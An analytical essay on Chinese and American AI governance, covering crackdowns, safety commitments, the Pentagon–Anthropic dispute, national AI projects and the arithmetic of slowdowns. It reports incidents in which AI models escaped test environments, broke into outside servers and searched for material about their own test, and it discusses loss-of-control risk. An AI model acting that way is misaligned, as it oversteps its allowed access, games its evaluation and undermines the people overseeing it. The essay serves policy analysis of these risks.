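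The lag in calendar time can also grow, because the follower does its research with weaker AI. In the scenario, China is only two months behind in August 2027, but its models make its research on algorithms 10 times as fast, while American models make American research 25 times as fast. A short delay when AI is speeding up research this much could therefore lead to a longer one.

Compute limits how far this can go. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times faster, because researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Leaks and theft would also help the follower. The lower estimate of 1.4 may mean that other labs have gained less from AI than Anthropic has, in which case the leader's advantage is still modest.

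If AI becomes able to do most of a researcher's work, losing some human researchers would slow a country's AI progress less than it does now, and losing chips would slow it more, because chips both train the models and run the automated researchers. A forecaster who expects this soon should give more weight to Beijing's decisions about chip imports than to its travel bans.

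## Does the power to crack down let a state make AI labs safer?

Beijing stopped the world's largest share offering two days before it began, so it could presumably also stop a dangerous AI model. But it has mostly used its power over companies for purposes other than preventing an AI catastrophe, and it relaxed its AI rules in 2023 once Chinese models looked weak.

The optimistic argument about crackdowns and safety needs four premises:

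1. The state can stop a product or a company quickly.
2. Labs can't evade the state.
3. The state would use its power against catastrophic risks, such as an AI system escaping human control.
4. The state would hold firm while a rival country advanced.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that their chances are 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent, each assuming that the premises before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3). Making the state certain to act quickly would raise that to only 10 per cent, while doubling its chance of holding firm would raise it to 17. If the doubts are mainly about what officials want and how long they will persist, getting better at crackdowns adds little safety.

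### Power to stop a lab

There is strong evidence that China can act quickly against technology firms. Chinese app stores removed Didi's app within days of the CAC opening a review of the company, and within weeks of ChatGPT becoming popular, regulators told Tencent and Ant to cut off access to it. Democracies can act about as fast. Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT withdrawn in Italy in 2023, and an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone in June 2026. The main difference is that a company in China has little hope of overturning such an order in court.

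A state's ability to act quickly does not help once a lab has published a model's weights. Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and officials cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Beijing would have to act before release, when it might not know what a model can do.

Labs can't easily escape the Chinese state by moving. Manus shifted its staff to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, but Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale and barred two founders from leaving China. Hiding what they are building is easier, because a training run looks much the same from outside whether or not the resulting model is dangerous. Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese leaders as powerful but poorly informed, and their lack of information is a bigger problem with AI labs than it was with shopping sites. Leicht and Singer (2026),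 in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with the pace of AI. Beijing has also made inspection harder by requiring companies to keep most of their permitted H200 chips outside the mainland.

### What Beijing has used the power for

Before ChatGPT, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control, according to Singer and Sheehan. The CAC's later chatbot audits focused on whether answers to politically sensitive questions were acceptable. Antitrust, financial risk and data security explain most of the campaign against the platforms, and the controls of 2025 and 2026 were meant to keep people and technology in the country. None of these actions was aimed at the risk that a model might escape human control.

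The 2023 rules on generative AI also apply only to services offered to the public, which leaves out some of the most worrying cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong Yan described the incident in a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit security flaws. Its researchers had loosened the models' safety limits but had not given them direct internet access. The models escaped the test environment through a flaw they found, then searched Hugging Face because it might hold material about the test.

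A Chinese lab running the same test would not have needed approval from the CAC, because the public wasn't using the models. Laws against hacking would have applied only after the incident. Such incidents may not be rare. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems three times in more than 141,000 evaluations, according to iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

Chinese interest in these risks has grown since 2023, when senior academics close to the government began to talk about loss of human control. The table lists the main steps since then. Singer and Sheehan describe the first four.

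| Date | Step | What it requires of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | nothing, since it sets out principles |
| July 2024 | Party plenum calls for a system to supervise AI safety | nothing until agencies write rules |
| Around January 2025 | Sixteen companies publish safety commitments | whatever each company promised |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association launched | nothing |
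| 3 November 2026 | NDRC announces plan for safety standards | risk management and disclosure, once rules exist |
| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* publishes essay on AI governance | nothing |

The sixteen companies' commitments closely resemble those that developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The association's name, which includes both "Safety" and "Development", fits that judgement.

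The NDRC's plan could matter most because its safety standards could cover testing inside a lab, which the 2023 rules don't cover. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. But the standards don't exist yet, and Caixin noted the next day that China still had no single national law on AI.

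The *Qiushi* essay has attracted more attention abroad. Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reported Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also said that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy.

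Qing Yuan's essay recommends that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and it does not propose slowing down. This cooperation may be sensible diplomacy, but working together on flood warnings would do almost nothing about the danger the essay describes.

Even so, Beijing seems more likely than it did in 2022 to use its power against catastrophic risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. Beijing could also adapt its censorship system. The CAC already has a register of algorithms, experience with AI companies and a set of tests for every chatbot, and it could add questions about biological weapons or self-copying to those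 tests with little extra work. A ruling party that cares so much about control also has its own reasons to fear software that nobody controls. Only a rule or an enforcement case would show that these motives are strong enough to make Beijing act.

### Holding firm while a rival advances

The evidence on whether Beijing would hold firm is less encouraging. When ChatGPT showed that China was behind, officials softened their draft rules and put off a national AI law. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, captured the mood in an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

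The best counterexample is zero-COVID. Beijing kept up its lockdowns until the end of 2022, at great economic cost and after most other countries had given them up, so it can bear heavy losses for a long time to avert a danger it takes seriously. But officials could see people dying of COVID abroad, and the lockdowns did not give the United States a lead in a strategic technology. A pause in AI would guard against a danger that nobody has yet seen, and a rival might pull ahead in the meantime. Beijing also ended zero-COVID quickly once protests broke out and the economy sagged.

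In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down (SCSP (2026), *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. In November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

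The post also describes Chinese labs openly pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the idea "very plain". A government determined to prevent loss of control would probably take an early interest in such work, but the rules Beijing has published so far do not cover it.

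Beijing's public response to calls for a slowdown was hostile, but this may be weaker evidence of its position than it seems. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading labs to slow down. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that official criticism mostly concerned what Amodei had said about China. He had also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs, so that the American lead would leave room to slow down.

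Sheehan and Zhuang note that in June and July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had also said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media covered these statements, but officials did not reply. This fits Sheehan and Zhuang's reading that Beijing objected to Amodei's passages on China, although officials may simply have paid less attention in the summer.

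Outside government, Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives and whether a slowdown could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. These conversations are evidence that some people in Beijing are considering the idea, but they don't show that anyone who could order a slowdown supports one.

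### When the state wants fewer limits

The four premises assume that the state is more cautious than the labs. In the Anthropic dispute the state was less cautious, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. American officials acted quickly, Anthropic could avoid the order only through the courts, and the pressure has lasted nine months. Coercion worked roughly as described in the optimistic argument, but officials used it to try to remove safety limits.

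The government has a serious argument in reply, that the president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do because voters elected them and did not elect Anthropic. A missile maker does not choose the targets. If every supplier could set its own conditions, the military's rules would depend on which products it had bought, and a supplier could change those rules during a war. People who like Anthropic's conditions might not like another company's.

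This is a good argument against letting a supplier control military operations, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier that declines to sell on the buyer's terms. The Pentagon's demand for access for "all lawful purposes" also protects the public only as far as the law does, and legislators have been slow to write laws for AI. Other labs have now seen that keeping its own limits on use can cost a company billions of dollars in business, if Anthropic's estimate is right.

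Anthropic and the US government may have disagreed less about the limits than about who should set them. According to jacquesthibs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the November meeting in Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions. That is close to one of the assurances Anthropic had wanted.

### Should the state run the labs?

Some people want governments to go further than crackdowns and direct frontier AI themselves, mainly for security reasons. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and warns of sabotage as well as espionage. It cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project" from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024)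 that the government would have to take charge because a start-up could not protect or safely manage superintelligence.

Security matters for safety as well as competition, because if a lab pauses when its model looks dangerous and spies then steal the model, someone else can continue developing it. A single national project would also have no domestic competitor pushing it to skip tests, and officials could pause it with one order.

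Opponents worry most about concentrated power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the labs would put too much power in too few hands, while its effects on security and on the race with China were unclear. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke rivals, who might respond with sabotage.

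The other main objection is secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret project would have too few experts checking its safety work. METR was able to examine Anthropic's internal data in 2026, and British and American agencies were able to test Kimi K3 themselves. A classified project might allow some of this, but outsiders would have trouble publishing what they found.

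China's experience somewhat supports the worry about criticism. Chinese AI companies were fairly free to set their own frontier safety policies, according to Singer and Sheehan, but may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unwritten expectations. A Chinese lab that wanted stricter limits than officials did would take a risk, as Anthropic did, but with less protection from the courts.

The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that governments are willing to pause. Its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious programme, but the rest carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but by then the project had other reasons to continue, and it tested the first bomb that July.

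Most of the benefits of state control don't require the state to own or merge the labs. Governments already vet staff and protect secrets at private defence companies. A law could also let officials halt a training run under stated conditions while leaving several labs in competition. Officials would still have a lot of power, but rival labs, courts and outside testers could still check how they used it. The case for a merger is strongest if domestic competition is the main reason labs take risks. Even then, competition between countries would remain, and a national project might make it worse.

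### Is fear of falling behind a reason to avoid rules?

Politicians in Washington often argue against safety rules by pointing to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down to avoid losing control of AI but can't unless China does, and China won't.

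The claim that China won't slow down is the weakest step in the argument. Beijing has never received a concrete offer of a joint slowdown that didn't also involve holding China back, so we don't know how it would respond. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that talk of a race damages AI policy in both countries and undermines cooperation. Each side can then assume the other would refuse without finding out.

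America could also slow down alone for a while. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and cuts its pace to a share s of normal, while the follower continues as before. The follower catches up after L/(1 − s) months. With a four-month lead, the leader could run at half speed for eight months or stop completely for four. With a three-month lead, roughly how far open-weight models trailed in early December, it could run at half speed for six months or stop for three. The real periods would probably be longer, because Chinese labs learn from American ones and would have less to copy. But a lead of this size could not sustain a slowdown lasting several years.

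Fear of falling behind is therefore a good reason to reject a long pause that only one country observes, but a poor reason to reject rules that use up little of a country's lead. OpenAI voluntarily held GPT-4 back for seven months, so a month or two of required testing would often fit into time that labs already spend. Rules on security or incident reporting need not delay training, though they would take some staff time. China's licensing system delayed chatbots by about five months in 2023 and seems to have done little harm to the underlying models.

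The fall in new apps under Europe's privacy law suggests that a rule's scope matters more than how much warning companies get. A safety rule for the few labs that train frontier models would not apply to most of the industry. It could still slow those labs, which determine a country's standing in frontier AI, so it should require only measures that reduce serious risk.

Predictability also matters because safety regulators depend on what labs tell them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own. Where officials can impose a billion-dollar fine without giving their full reasons, as the CAC did with Didi, companies have good reason to keep such incidents quiet. The NDRC wants Chinese labs to report incidents and vulnerabilities, and it has promised transition periods, guidance and "sandboxes" in which companies can experiment under supervision.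 Those promises will be hard to believe while the CAC's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot remains open, with no published charges and no limit on the penalty. A lab that discovers its model has escaped a test may not report it if the government might respond by shutting the lab down.
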